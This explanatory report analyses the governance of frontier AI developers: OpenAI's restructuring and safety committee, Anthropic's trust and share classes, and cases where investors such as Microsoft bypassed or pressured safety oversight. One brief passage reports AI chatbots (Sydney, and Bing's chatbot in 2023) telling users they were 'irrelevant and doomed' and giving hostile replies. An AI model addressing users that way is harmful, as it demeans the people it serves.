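OpenAI has consistently argued that its critics misunderstand its structure. In the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations rested on "serious misconceptions". After the deal closed, Taylor called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the two states, and that the company was better for them.

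The claim about governance has some merit. Few companies have a charter that forbids directors to consider profit on even one subject, and few give an outside nonprofit the power to stop a product. Even Not For Private Gain, which regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, called the final terms a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal. Scholars have been more doubtful about such structures in general. Before OpenAI completed the restructuring, the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggested that the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well equipped to ensure safety.

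In November 2026, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If the SSC sees their findings directly, this would partly make up for its lack of staff. Christiano asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the company has disclosed far less about the committee that oversees its models than about the models themselves.

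### What the Musk verdict settled

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, sued over its turn toward profit. He argued that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he gave the money for. The verdict in May 2026 went against him because he had sued too late.

Because the verdict was about timing, it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their obligations to the charity, whether the foundation received fair value in 2025, or whether the company's directors follow their duty to consider only the mission. It also does not prevent the attorneys general from acting, since they have their own powers over charities. California's agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having given it accurate information. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

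The trial was more useful than its result for judging the foundation's control, because it made public Kolter's account of the two delays, Taylor's description of the nonprofit and Schizer's analysis of the new dismissal rule.

### The planned stock-market listing

By June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's chief financial officer told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the foundation's power to appoint directors, which lasts as long as the foundation keeps its special stock. But selling new shares would further dilute the foundation's economic stake and make it easier for the other stockholders to remove directors.

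Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights would also survive a listing. The memorandum requires OpenAI to send California the contract and any material amendments, but not to publish them. The public filing for a listing may therefore be outsiders' first chance to read what the committee can refuse.

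## Who controls Anthropic: the trust, the founders or the stockholders?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and the Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders own, share control of Anthropic. Ordinary stockholders belong to neither. The LTBT elects four of the seven directors. The Founder LLC casts 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else stockholders decide, including the other three board seats. Neither group normally approves individual models; management, which founders lead, does that.

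### The special shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
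| T | The trust, with a single share | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | The Founder LLC, with a single share | No | 50.1% on general stockholder matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Classes T and F vote on different matters, so their percentages can't be added together. The trust has no vote on a merger or a stockholder proposal, and the Founder LLC has no vote on the trust's seats.

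The LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and the company still calls him a co-founder. But Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that he has no say over the Class F share.

### Why new shares don't dilute the founders

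At many founder-led companies, the founders' shares carry a fixed number of votes, so their percentage falls when the company issues more voting stock. Anthropic's charter fixes the percentage instead. If A is the number of Class A votes, the number of Class F votes is:

F = A × 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004 × A

Suppose there are 10 billion Class A shares. Class F then has about 10.04 billion of the 20.04 billion votes, or 50.1%. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, Class F's votes rise to about 12.05 billion out of 24.05 billion, which is still 50.1%. If Class F's votes had been fixed at 10.04 billion, the founders would have dropped to 45.6% and lost their majority.

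The founders' real majority is larger, because they own Class A shares too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion in all. In the example with 10 billion Class A shares, that would add 8.4 percentage points, giving them 58.5% of the vote when all seven agree. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo.

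A founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F. The remaining 4.8 million shares would be worth about $400 million at the $83 offering price. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could do so without losing their place in the LLC. A founder who has given away most of their stock loses less money when a safety delay lowers the share price. They also lose less when they make a bad business decision, which is the usual objection to separating votes from ownership.

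### When founders disagree or leave

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F vote. If no majority forms, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favor a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders split 70% to 30% in favor. The Class F votes then also split 70% to 30%, and the merger passes if it needs only a simple majority. Ordinary stockholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders deadlock.

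A founder loses their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Each founder can name successors in ranked order, and Dina reports that the lists are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't know who might later hold part of the deciding vote.

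The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Lichtenberg describes this as a count of the seven founders, but Reuters reports that successors also count. If successors count, the arrangement could last for decades. Control could also become much more concentrated, because with three members left, two people could direct 50.1% of the votes.

Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will have all the general votes, and the board will become staggered. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. If each group contains one of the three general seats, an investor with most of the Class A votes would need three annual meetings to win them all, and the trust would still elect the other four directors. If the trust's share were gone too,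 the staggered board would only delay a takeover, because the investor could win a majority of the board in two meetings.

### Replacing a director

If the trustees decide that a director they elected is too willing to release risky models, they can remove that director and elect another. The founders cannot use their Class F stock to stop them.

The trust's choice isn't entirely free, however. Zinner reports that its pick for one of its four seats needs additional approval. The board's nominating and governance committee can also refuse some of the trust's choices and send them to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee and so helps decide when to challenge the trust, though the employees may then agree with the trust.

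It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Many have a financial interest in the company's growth and report to managers who answer to the founders, but many also joined because of its stated mission. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped reverse their board's dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Anthropic's arrangement gives employees a formal vote on some governance disputes. This is more orderly than a threatened walkout, but it could also make it easier for management to use employees' support against the trust.

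The three general seats are much simpler. Four founders who agree can fill them, whatever the public stockholders want.

### Changing the charter or ending the trust's power

Under Delaware law, the board ordinarily proposes a charter amendment and the stockholders then vote on it. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors can therefore stop an amendment before it reaches a vote, and the founders can defeat it in the vote. An amendment that would worsen the special rights of one class generally needs that class's approval too, so the founders could not use an ordinary amendment to take away the trust's board seats.

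The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, before the listing, protected the trust in the same way. loops found no provision in it that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes.

Mowshowitz concludes instead from the October listing documents that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Both readings may be right, because the September charter predates Classes E and F. One way they could do so is through the employee vote on the trust's choices. There may be others, since *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as voting on specified protections. A coalition of founders and employees would leave out Amazon, Google and the public stockholders.

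This is a large change from the trust's original design. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time, reportedly to 85%. Critics worried that the company's main investors might one day reach that threshold together.

The 85% rule probably no longer exists in its original form. It was absent from the September charter, and the route Mowshowitz describes depends on employees instead. A version of it could still exist in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its listing documents. If the threshold applied to today's general votes, outside investors could not reach it alone, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9%. Even with the founders' 50.1%, reaching 85% would take another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The listing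 therefore made the trust safer from investors, because any attempt to dismantle it would now need the founders' votes.

Stockholders may be able to enforce the trust's terms, which is a weaker power than a right to abolish it. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a goal and has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting that goal. The original agreement therefore let the company enforce the terms, as well as groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough.

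Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone else. KSL reports that even if the new holder were not committed to the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. That requirement would be a poor substitute for trustees who choose the board, because Delaware's weak balancing duty gives directors so much discretion.

### Withholding a model

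The trust can affect a particular model only through the board, which acts through management. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. How much control the trust has over a release therefore depends on which of the trustees, the board and management disagree with each other.

If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model and the trust's four directors wanted to hold it back, the directors could win a board vote 4–3 and order him to wait. With one of their seats empty, the vote could tie 3–3. The pre-listing charter let the chief executive break ties, so under that charter Amodei could then have released the model.

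If Amodei wanted to withhold a model and public investors objected, the investors could complain, sell their shares or sue, but not outvote the founders. The structure gives a safety decision the most protection in this situation.

The trust's directors could also be the ones pressing for a release, and they could outvote a cautious chief executive. Nothing in the share structure makes them more careful than the founders. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell is a former White House official. The third, Reed Hastings, co-founded Netflix. All three have experience running large organizations, but none is known mainly for technical work on AI safety.

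The trustees could also disagree with their own directors and replace them, but a model might be on sale before the new directors met. The September charter gave the trust advance notice of some events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice, loops suggests, was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. An ordinary release to customers is not such a transfer. The clearest exception to the trust's indirect role is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires the trust's approval for releases that Anthropic justifies by pointing to the danger rivals' models already pose.

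### How the legal tests treat the two groups

| Test | The trust | The Founder LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's 2025 definition | Control: it elects a majority of the board | Probably control: it has most of the general votes, and its members run the business |
| US merger filing rule | Control: 57.1% under the FTC staff's formula | No control: 21.5% under the same formula |
| EU merger law | Control: it appoints most of the board | Unclear: it cannot appoint most of the board, but its members lead management |
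| UK merger law | At least material influence | At least material influence |
| CFIUS, if the holder were foreign | Control: it can choose most directors through a special share | Very likely control: it can decide mergers and other important matters |

The 21.5% is the LLC's 50.1% of the general vote multiplied by the three-sevenths of the board which that vote elects. The LLC can have a majority of the votes for Delaware's purposes but less than a quarter for the FTC's.

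Under Delaware law, then, Anthropic probably has two controlling stockholders, each owing a duty of loyalty to the other stockholders. This duty adds little for founders who are directors or officers, since they already owe one in those roles. It could matter for a successor who votes in the LLC but has no job at the company. The trustees hold no Anthropic stock, so they are less likely to face the conflicts of interest that lead to lawsuits against controllers.

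Under Nasdaq's own test, a listed company is a "controlled company" if one person, group or company holds more than half the voting power for the election of directors. KSL attributes Anthropic's controlled status to the trust's power over the board, not to the founders' 50.1%. A controlled company does not need a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors, and Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. The trust's majority therefore lets a founder sit on a committee that can refuse some of the trust's choices.

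### The trust's record

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, presented the trust as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would, over time, gain the power to elect most of the board. They had advised Anthropic as outside counsel, so their article explains the intention well but is not a neutral assessment.

The trust was slow to use its power to appoint directors. It appointed its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, Hastings, a year later. Under a timetable reported in 2024, it should have been able to choose three of the five directors by November 2024. Its appointees seem to have first held a majority, four of the seven seats, in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. That majority ended less than six weeks later, when Kreps stepped down on 22 May, and loops still listed his seat as vacant on 7 October.

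There may be good reasons for the delays. Few people are qualified, willing to serve and free of conflicts of interest, and loops presumes that Kreps left because of one. A careful search is also better than quickly appointing someone who defers to management. But filling seats is the trustees' one clear power, and an empty seat reduces the trust's influence whatever the reason for it.

Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. One of the others was Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds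 support him, but trustees can take expert advice, and they don't need a career in machine learning to judge whether executives are being candid.

Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. However, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Although nobody has shown that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, trustees who can move straight into senior posts have some reason to stay on good terms with the executives they help oversee. A waiting period of a year or two would reduce the problem.

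The best-known example of the trust's influence on a model is its reported advice on the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of the model's strength in cybersecurity. This is evidence that management consulted the trustees on a serious decision, but not that the trustees could have imposed the restriction or that Anthropic would have released the model more widely without them. A case in which management wanted a broad release but gave way to the trustees would be much stronger evidence of their power.

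The trustees can also comment publicly on Anthropic. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from them, and the company plans to publish a report every year. The trustees could use those pages to criticize management in front of investors and regulators, which might be quicker than replacing directors. But Anthropic publishes the report about itself, so the trustees would be more independent if they could also publish on their own.

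### Protection from investors, or power for insiders?

The structure protects fairly well against pressure from investors, because stockholders who dislike a costly safety delay can't replace the board responsible for it. Power is also less concentrated than at a company with a single dominant founder, since no individual can direct Class F and the trust chooses most of the directors.

The argument against protecting insiders from investors is that the insiders may be wrong. The protection helps safety only when they are more careful than the investors. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting stockholders who had tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. Meta's founder has enough votes to defeat such proposals, and so do Anthropic's founders. If Class A holders proposed stricter testing, four founders could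 vote it down.

The seven founders are also a weaker check on one another than seven unconnected people would be. They left OpenAI together, two of them are siblings, and they have stayed united for more than five years. They are therefore unlikely to deadlock and leave the decision to public stockholders.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, the law professor who examined the listing documents, described choosing five trustees for such consequential work as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about independence. There is now somewhat less reason for doubt, because existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and three of the four current trustees were not among the first five. However, the trustees must give the board's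 nominating committee advance notice of an appointment, and a founder sits on that committee.

A different problem is that the trust selects its own members. Trustees serve one-year terms but can renew them without limit, and neither stockholders nor the public elect them, so a complacent trust could go on choosing people who thought the same way. OpenAI's foundation has the same weakness, but Anthropic's structure is better in one respect because its trustees are separate from the company's board, while most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's. OpenAI's structure is better at giving a safety body direct power over releases, because its Safety and Security Committee can halt one and Anthropic's trust normally can't.

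Evidence from other companies gives investors some reason to accept limited votes, but it doesn't show whether founders with secure control run safer companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This gap may exist simply because the most sought-after companies are the ones able to demand such terms.

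The trust has the stronger legal claim to control Anthropic, since it elects a majority of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. The founders probably have more influence over an ordinary safety decision, because they run the company, fill three board seats and can call on employees to resist some of the trust's choices. The trust would have to oppose the founders openly to show that its board majority counts for more, and it isn't known to have done so.

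### What Anthropic tells investors about the cost of safety

Anthropic warns prospective investors in its listing documents that they may lose money because of its mission. According to Ya Libnan, the company says its structure may lead it to make choices that conflict with investors' financial interests in the short, medium or long term, and that these choices could lower the value of Class A stock. This warning is stronger than the usual promise that caution will pay off eventually, because it includes the long term.

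The documents also give examples of what Anthropic has already given up. It limited access to Mythos Preview, and it chose not to develop image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, to direct computing power to research and safety. Limiting access to Mythos Preview was a clear safety decision with a commercial cost, but the decision about generators is harder to classify, because a company short of computing power might also skip them to concentrate on more profitable products.

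Elsewhere Anthropic is more reassuring. It describes a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", which suggests that investors may seldom have to choose between them. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of advanced AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. He may be right about the tone, but a prospectus is a poor guide to how much a company would sacrifice, since its lawyers write it partly to sell stock and partly to prevent lawsuits.

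The warnings make it somewhat safer for directors to approve a costly delay. An investor who bought shares after reading that safety decisions might hurt returns would find it harder to claim in court that Anthropic had hidden the risk. But the warnings do not oblige Anthropic to delay anything, and an investor could not use them to force the company to withhold a dangerous model.

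## Have minority investors overridden safety decisions?

No public record shows a minority investor forcing a frontier developer to release a model it had decided to hold back. But investors have come close to overriding safety decisions at OpenAI. Microsoft tested an OpenAI model on the public without the safety review the two companies had agreed on, and about a year later it helped reverse the board's dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive. Other investors then made billions of dollars in funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure.

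An investor can override a safety decision in three ways:

- Blocking it by right. The investor uses a veto to stop something the decision needs, such as a sale of new shares to pay for a halt.
- Replacing the people who decide. The investor votes out the directors or executives responsible, or helps someone else to force them out.
- Changing their choices through money or supply. The same people stay in charge but reverse the decision because the investor has offered or threatened something, such as funding, computing power or jobs for the staff.

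Most known cases lack at least one element of a full override: an investor's use of its power, a decision about safety, or a changed outcome.

### Microsoft's reported veto over mergers

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, Dario Amodei was a research leader there. His top safety demand was the promise in OpenAI's charter to help a safety-minded rival that got close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Tech Brew, drawing on his notes, reported that he found out as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival.

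Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so he is not a neutral witness, but notes from his time at the company are better evidence than a recollection years later. Microsoft isn't known to have used the veto, and OpenAI has never declared a rival close enough to trigger the promise. Even if Microsoft had used the veto, OpenAI could still have stopped competing with the rival, or helped it without a merger.

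### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in a 2023 account of its safety policies. Models that reached capability thresholds set by the two companies needed the board's review before their first public release or their use in another product. The board's processes dated from 2021.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this publicly in 2024, and a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026 gave a fuller account. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but the company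 later confirmed that they did.

Microsoft's earlier statements had been vague on this point. In November 2022 a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) quoted a Microsoft spokesperson describing Sydney as a chat feature "based on earlier models" that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. The spokesperson didn't say in that statement which model the 2022 users were talking to.

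It's not entirely clear from the reports what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam Online writes that OpenAI advised against the test, but also that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if more junior staff gave the advice. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting where Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

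This case concerns safety more directly than any other involving an investor, because Microsoft skipped a review meant to catch dangerous behavior before it reached the public. But it doesn't fit any of the three kinds of override well. Microsoft didn't have to veto anything, replace anyone or threaten to withhold money, because it already had the model and its own search engine to put it in. OpenAI's board also hadn't decided to hold the model back, since it didn't know about the test, though the review Microsoft skipped might have led to such a decision.

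Something similar may have happened when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot to the public in February 2023. OpenAI had warned of the risks of releasing a chatbot based on the unfinished GPT-4, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft went ahead, and within days users were publishing hostile and erratic replies from the chatbot. This is weaker evidence of an override, because OpenAI appears to have warned Microsoft without refusing consent.

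### Five days in November 2023

The Indian test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The events that followed are the closest thing on record to investors replacing the people who oversee safety:

- 17 November: Four of the nonprofit's six directors (McCauley, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
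- 18 November: Investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return, and talks began.
- 19 November: The talks failed, and the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.
- 20 November: Most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The signatories eventually numbered more than 700 of about 770, or over 90%. Sutskever signed too.
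- 21 November: The board agreed to bring Altman back under a new board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats, as Courthouse News notes. D'Angelo stayed.

Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI's business, but it had no vote on the nonprofit's board and no legal right to reverse the dismissal. Some other investors looked into suing the directors but never did. McCauley later testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. The structure kept investors from voting the directors out, though it couldn't prevent employees from leaving.

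Microsoft's job offer made that threat much more credible. In their letter to the directors, the signatories said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology and ran the machines that trained it, so employees who moved could have resumed their work fairly quickly. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been ready to hire OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff, and had begun planning almost as soon as it heard about the dismissal (The American Bazaar).

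The offer put pressure on people who distrusted Microsoft as well as on the directors. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture investor, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Thrive reportedly signaled that the sale might not go ahead without Altman. An employee expecting to sell $3 million of shares would have had a strong reason to want him back, whatever they thought of the board's case.

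Microsoft had its own reasons to protect the partnership. In a January 2023 memo, which GeekWire described in its coverage of the trial, Microsoft president Brad Smith projected a $92 billion return on the company's cumulative investment of $13 billion. Nadella testified that the investment had meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". That dependency also limited Microsoft's leverage, since OpenAI's collapse would have damaged Microsoft's products and investment.

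Microsoft didn't openly threaten to abandon the company. On 19 November, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) affirmed Microsoft's commitment to the partnership. Two days later, Nadella called the changes to the board a "first essential step" toward better governance. This looks more like preparation for either outcome than an ultimatum, but the job offer would have pressured the board whether or not Microsoft intended it to.

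### Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced direct evidence of Microsoft's influence over the new board. On 21 November 2023, while Altman was negotiating his return, he discussed candidates by text message with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. GeekWire published the names from an unredacted copy:

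| Candidate | Microsoft's reaction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Scott gave a "strong, strong no", and Nadella objected | She did not join |
| Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, but Nadella objected | He did not join |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | She joined in 2024 |
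| Larry Summers | Smith called him "too risky a proposition" | He joined in November 2023 |

Nadella testified that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, which is a commercial objection. Musk's lawyer asked him why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity".

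Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the nonprofit's directors (California Insider). The evidence supports "vetted" but not "approved". Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with" his proposed board, which suggests that their agreement mattered to him. But Summers joined despite Smith's doubts, and Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him and that Altman had started the discussions.

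The messages show that a minority investor had a say in choosing the people who would oversee OpenAI's safety decisions, although it had no formal right to one. They do not show that it was trying to weaken safety. The court never ruled on what the messages meant, because it dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with the rest of the case (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

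Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. OpenAI later broke up both of its long-term safety teams, including hers. But the new board created the Safety and Security Committee, which has since delayed models. Neither development shows what the old directors would have done or can be traced to Microsoft.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

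After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The main finding, Stokel-Walker reports, was that a breakdown in trust had prompted the decision, not concerns about AI safety. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

Independent evidence supports this. Shear, whom the old board had chosen, wrote on 20 November 2023 that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Nobody has identified a model that the board was trying to delay or halt that weekend.

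But the review is hard to check. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, one of the journalists behind the *New Yorker* investigation, said that WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. The departing directors had demanded the review as a condition of leaving, but Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the settlement, oversaw it.

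Some of the broken trust concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). McCauley gave similar evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. A board of directors that cannot rely on the chief executive's account of safety reviews cannot supervise them, even if it has no objection to any particular model.

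The review's finding therefore seems correct but narrow. The dismissal was not a safety decision, so reversing it did not override one. But the board was trying to remove a chief executive whose reports it needed in order to oversee safety, and Microsoft helped to defeat that attempt. The next board to consider such a step would know that it had failed once.

### Funding that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

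Over the following two years, investors more openly tied their funding to OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and the investors could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not complete its conversion from nonprofit control within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

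The $20 billion at risk was more than OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Under terms like these, any director or official who delayed the restructuring also put the money at risk. But OpenAI's management already wanted to restructure, partly to make raising money easier, so the deadlines may mainly have helped it overcome other people's objections.

OpenAI's restructuring affected who would make safety decisions, though it wasn't a safety decision either. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were the main obstacle to the original plan, and the version completed in October 2025 kept the nonprofit in control.

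SoftBank accepted the revised structure and completed its investment in December. Investors got the restructuring they had made a condition, including an end to the caps on their returns, but the nonprofit kept control. David Schizer, the nonprofit law expert who testified for Musk, argued that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return, but his complaint was about money rather than power over safety. The two states obtained more concessions on power over safety than OpenAI had first offered, and the investors still paid.

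A developer without a charitable parent would not have had this protection, because the attorneys general stepped in as supervisors of charities. If investors in an ordinary company made their next $20 billion conditional on abolishing its safety committee, no official would have the same automatic reason to step in.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic came under heavy pressure to give up two limits on the use of its Claude models. It wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

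Anthropic's refusal to support certain uses was a safety decision because it restricted the model. The pressure came from a customer with state power, not from a stockholder. Investors had some reason to want a settlement, because a long fight with the government could lose the company contracts in the months before its stock-market listing. If any of them argued for one in private, they did not get their way, since Anthropic kept both limits.

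The share structure explains only part of that. Anthropic took its position before the November listing, when the founders did not yet have their guaranteed 50.1% of general votes. The founders ran the company and had publicly staked its reputation on the two limits, so abandoning the limits would have been damaging even if investors had been free to demand it.

### Developers with an outright controller

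Minority investors may not be the main threat to safety commitments, because two examples suggest that these commitments are no firmer at a developer that a single owner controls.

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. They later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure with independent oversight, because they worried about a single company controlling very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to the new structure. DeepMind's leaders had no votes to force Google to agree, and no other investor could support them.

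Google has since changed some of its commitments on its own authority. In February 2025 it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, but it did not publish a safety report for the model until April. Critics argued that the delay broke a promise Google made to governments in Seoul in 2024. No minority investor is known to have demanded either step.

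Wealth can also make it easier for a controller to be cautious. In 2021 and 2022, Google withheld its LaMDA chatbot from general release, partly because of concerns about false and harmful answers. It announced a public chatbot only in February 2023, about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Google seems to have changed its mind because of competition rather than pressure from its own stockholders.

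xAI is a clearer case, because Musk founded it in 2023 and has controlled it ever since. It began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline in May for a final version, and released one in August. In July 2025 it launched its Grok 4 model without a safety report, which followed the next month.

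Musk presents himself as an advocate of AI safety. He told the court that the way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). But *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he admitted he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI publishes them. Campbell was critical of OpenAI but thought xAI's approach to safety was probably worse. She had never worked at xAI, so the missed deadline and the late report are better evidence than her opinion.

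Musk had once tried to control OpenAI as well. He testified that he initially sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, which he expected to be diluted as the company grew (PBS). OpenAI refused, and he stopped funding it. That did not change OpenAI's decision, but it left the company looking for another large backer, and it found Microsoft.

At both Google and xAI, having an outright controller made safety commitments easier to change. Two companies are too few to support a general rule, and a controller who cared a great deal about safety could keep a promise that scattered investors would abandon, though only for as long as the controller stayed committed to it. Both companies weakened or delayed safety commitments without any minority investor needing to override anyone.

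### Did employees and executives matter more?

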